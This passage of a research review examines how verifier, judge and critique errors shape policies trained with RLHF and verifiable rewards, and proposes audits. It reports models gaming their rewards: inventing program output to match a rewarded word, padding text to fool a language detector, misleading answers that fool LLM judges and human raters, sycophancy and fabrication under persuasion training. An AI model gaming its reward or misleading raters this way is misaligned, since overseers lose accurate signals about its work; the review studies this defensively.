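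Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenge the more optimistic results. They re-examined a data set that earlier researchers had treated as entirely wrong and found that at least 16% of its answers were right. When they removed those answers and trained a model on the rest, its accuracy was 8% to 10% lower than with clean data. Even 10% wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 1.5%.

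Zhu and Kang also studied real human mistakes by correcting 372 of 600 database queries in a widely used training set. Models trained on the original version were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected one. These errors are not strictly random, because real mistakes depend on the question. It is therefore fair to say that independent random errors mostly weaken the signal, but not safe to assume the same of ordinary labeling mistakes.

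### Consistent errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested consistent errors directly by training two small models on arithmetic with specific mistakes built into the verifier. A perfect verifier would have raised the models' accuracy from about 20% to 90%.

| Verifier's mistake | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random rejections or acceptances | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
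| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Much slower, but accuracy still improves |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to almost zero |

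Wrongful rejections did limited damage because the models could write a correct answer another way. When the verifier rejected English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. The other model kept most of its English and added repeated words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both solutions earned the reward, but a developer wouldn't want either.

When the verifier accepted wrong answers, the models had an easier way to earn the reward than solving the problem. A verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all answers then earned the same reward, so the models had little left to learn from it.

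The two trigger words had different effects because only "python" changed how the model did the arithmetic. The model could write "Certainly!" and then use the correct method. It learned to include "python" by writing code and making up the program's output, which replaced that method.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a *conditional advantage*, which is how much better or worse answers containing a pattern score, on average, than other answers to the same question under a perfect verifier. Rewarding a common pattern tended to cause collapse if the pattern's value was negative and an early plateau if it was positive. Rare patterns with negative values faded away. A developer could use expert-graded answers to make the same calculation for a feature that a critic wrongly endorses.

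The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict how well training went. In one test, the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right number, above or below it. Accepting them on only one side produced fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, probably because the errors now pushed the model's answers in one direction. Similarly, a critic that misses only exaggerations makes fewer errors than one that misses both exaggerations and understatements, but it could do more to teach a policy to exaggerate.

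Consistent errors do the most harm when the policy can learn their pattern. Egashira and colleagues also tested a consistent error that the policy could hardly exploit, and that error only slowed training.

### Which error does more harm

These results suggest that consistently missing flaws is more dangerous than consistently raising false alarms. Elasky and colleagues make the same argument about reward labels, because approving a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning in the policy, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

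The argument is weaker when raters compare two answers, because they can't reject one without choosing the other. If a false alarm makes a rater prefer a flawed answer to a sound one, the label rewards the flaw, just as a missed flaw would. False alarms should therefore do more damage in pairwise comparisons than when raters accept or reject answers one at a time.

The damage also depends on what the policy gives up to avoid the false alarm. A programmer can easily manage without list multiplication. But if the critic objects whenever a medical answer admits uncertainty, the policy can avoid that complaint only by sounding more certain than it should. Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejects every answer in some domain, the model can't improve there.

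A developer with limited time should look first for flaws that the critic misses and that are easy to repeat, such as a confident phrase or an invented citation, and then for false alarms about something that good answers need. Unrelated mistakes matter less, as long as they remain uncommon.

Applying these results to RLHF relies on an analogy, because the verifier in these experiments scored each new answer directly, whereas critiques affect a policy through raters and a reward model. The analogy is reasonable, since a reward model that has learned a consistent mistake will repeat it on new answers, but the arithmetic experiments can't show how large the effects would be in RLHF.

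### When models train on the critiques

Some developers also use critiques as training text. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote video captions, trained experts criticized them, and the model revised them. The researchers trained another model on the captions, the preferences between old and revised captions, and the critiques. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to plant errors in the critiques and compared the results.

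| Critiques in the training data | Trained model prefers the better caption |
|---|---|
| Experts' critiques after a second quality check | 89.8% |
| Experts' critiques before that check | 73.1% |
| Problem stated without the correction | 67.2% |
| A necessary correction left out | 56.6% |
| A false claim added or substituted | 47.1% |

Guessing would score 50%, so false claims removed all of the model's ability to recognize the better caption. False claims did more harm here than omissions, the opposite of what the verifier experiments suggest. One likely reason is that the model learned to write the false claims itself. Both kinds of error worsened the model's own captions by about the same amount. On a measure of overlap with the experts' captions, they scored 12.1 with false claims, 12.5 with omissions, and 18.2 with the best critiques. No rater saw the altered critiques, and the experiment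 didn't test low, realistic error rates.

Misleading critiques can also hurt a model that only reads them. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* tested an older 14-billion-parameter model on difficult science questions, giving it four attempts at each. The model got at least one right answer on 74.8% of the questions without critiques, but only 68.2% after revising its answers with a critique known to have turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On an instruction-following test, however, revising with a misleading critique worked better than making a single attempt at each answer (81.6% against 72.3%).

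### Better judgments, worse policies

More accurate labels don't always train a better policy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used model judges to train small policies on medical and scientific questions. Each judge either marked a criterion as true or false, or gave a score from 0 to 10. With the stronger of two judges, the 0–10 scores were less accurate than the true-or-false labels in all four settings but produced a better policy in seven of eight comparisons.

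The finer scale helped because the judge's scores produced fewer ties. Training compares several answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question if all its answers tie. An audit should therefore report how often labels separate two answers, as well as how often the labels are right.

Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the judge wrote its verdict or its critique first. Policies did best, or tied for best, with the verdict first in 12 of 16 settings, including all eight with the weaker judge but only four of the eight with the stronger one. They suggest that a weak judge may anchor on its own inaccurate critique. This fits the case for having raters judge before they read a critique, but the gains were small, and the judges were models that wrote their own critiques.

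### How the policy adapts to the critic

A policy can learn to avoid critiques without seeing them, because it produces many answers and training reinforces whatever gets a higher reward. Suppose the critic stops objecting to a nested list when a comment above it states that every inner list is separate. Answers with the comment then get better labels, whether or not the comment is true. After enough training, the policy may also write the comment above code that has the shared-list bug.

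Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of adaptation in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated one large model as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and used those judges to train policies. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, the policies' scores from those judges kept rising while their scores from the large model began to fall.

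Policies trained by judges that reasoned first also scored very well with the large model, but some had learned a pattern of misleading answers that it rated highly. The same pattern fooled a different judge, GPT-4.1, on a public benchmark. In tests before training, the two types of judge had agreed with the large model about equally often, so those tests gave little warning of the problem. A developer can't rely on a second model to show that a policy has stopped improving and started exploiting its judge.

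Training on people's judgments can have similar effects. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared training on an imperfect reward with training on actual correctness. Training on the imperfect reward led people to approve more answers, including wrong ones. When models were trained on correctness instead, their answers became more accurate, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and wrongful approvals rose much less. The flaw in the reward therefore seems to explain much of the rise in wrongful approvals.

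Not every bias in the labels grows in training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) studied answers that tell users what they want to hear. People sometimes prefer such answers. Optimizing against a model of those preferences increased some forms of this behavior, but picking the best of many sampled answers reduced others. A developer therefore has to measure each suspected bias in the trained policy as well as in the labels.

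The policy's adaptation can make the critic look better than it is. In the list example, the share of the policy's answers in the wrongly flagged style drops from 5% to 0.6%. If the critic also raises false alarms on 5% of other sound answers, its overall false-alarm rate falls from 7.8% to 5.3% without any improvement to the critic. Developers should keep a fixed set of clean controls in every style, rather than testing the critic only on the newest policy's answers.

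### A critic that learns to persuade

A critic trained on raters' approval can likewise learn to be convincing instead of accurate. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding models only for how far they shifted people's beliefs, whether or not they did so honestly, substantially increased misaligned behavior, including fabrication. Guidance on acceptable strategies, a better starting model and a reward that also included honesty reduced the problem and made the models more persuasive.

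Training a critic is a milder case, because raters try to judge whether its claims are true. Planted errors give them something definite to check. McAleese and colleagues trained some critics without planted bugs, and these did much worse in automated tests than critics trained with them. The team suspects that raters agreed less on unmodified code, which produced a poorer reward model. Developers should also reward the critic for reporting no errors in clean controls.

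A critic and policy trained on the same raters' judgments could reinforce each other's mistakes. For example, if raters reward the critic for complaining about short answers, the policy will write longer ones, and the remaining short answers will look increasingly unusual to raters. No experiment described here tested this loop.

### The experiment still to be done

The most direct test would be to train one policy on labels from raters who saw critiques and another on labels from raters who didn't, then compare the policies. McAleese and colleagues called this the ideal evaluation in 2024 but considered it too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

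Several studies come close to following wrong critiques into both preference labels and the trained model. Cen and colleagues varied the quality of critiques and trained models on the results, but their raters wrote the critiques. Elasky and colleagues measured labels but didn't train a policy on them. *RLTHF* (2025) trained policies on AI labels, human labels and a mixture. On two data sets, AI labels plus targeted human corrections to 6% or 7% of the data gave better policies than fully human labels. This is encouraging for combining people and models, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of showing raters a critique.

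A developer whose raters record a verdict before and after each critique already has the data for a cheaper version of this experiment. The developer can train one reward model on the first verdicts and another on the final verdicts, using exactly the same answers, and then use each to train a small policy, with several repeats to allow for chance. Some of the first verdicts should come from sessions where raters are told beforehand that they won't see a critique.

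Experts, or tests that run the code, should evaluate both policies, since another model might share the critic's mistakes. The comparison should include ordinary questions and those where the critic is known to be weak. If the policy trained on final verdicts is better on average but worse in the weak areas, it has learned the critic's consistent errors in place of scattered human ones.

### Signs of trouble in the labels

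A developer can look for these signs without waiting for a trained policy:

- Raters agree with one another more after seeing critiques, but no more with experts who haven't seen them.
- Raters' final labels match the critic much more often than unassisted labels do.
- One label or complaint suddenly becomes common. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, one theme went from 4 uses to 19 when annotators saw suggestions.
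- Raters become more confident without becoming more accurate.
- The critic scores much better against assisted labels than against unassisted ones.
- Raters' preference for one kind of sound answer moves toward 50%, while overall accuracy barely changes.

After training starts, there are two more. The reward keeps rising while experts' ratings fall, or a useful style disappears from the policy's answers.

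An annotator's speed is a poor indicator of how much suggestions influence their labels. Annotators in the theme study worked no faster with suggestions, yet their labels changed substantially. One expert in the study by Choi and colleagues worked almost four times as fast with suggestions but agreed with the model only slightly more (62.2% against 59.6%).

In the list example, detecting the drop in overall accuracy from 90% to 88.1% would take about 4,300 labels with critiques and 4,300 without. Within the affected style, 20 comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish a 90% preference from a 52% one.

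Once the developer has found the problem, replacing the affected labels works better than adding a few good ones. If unassisted raters supplied a tenth of the labels for the style, the preference would rise only to 56% and the reward gap to 0.24. If they supplied half, the gap would be 0.90, less than half the proper 2.20. Using only unassisted labels for that style would restore the full gap, but the developer would have to collect enough of them.
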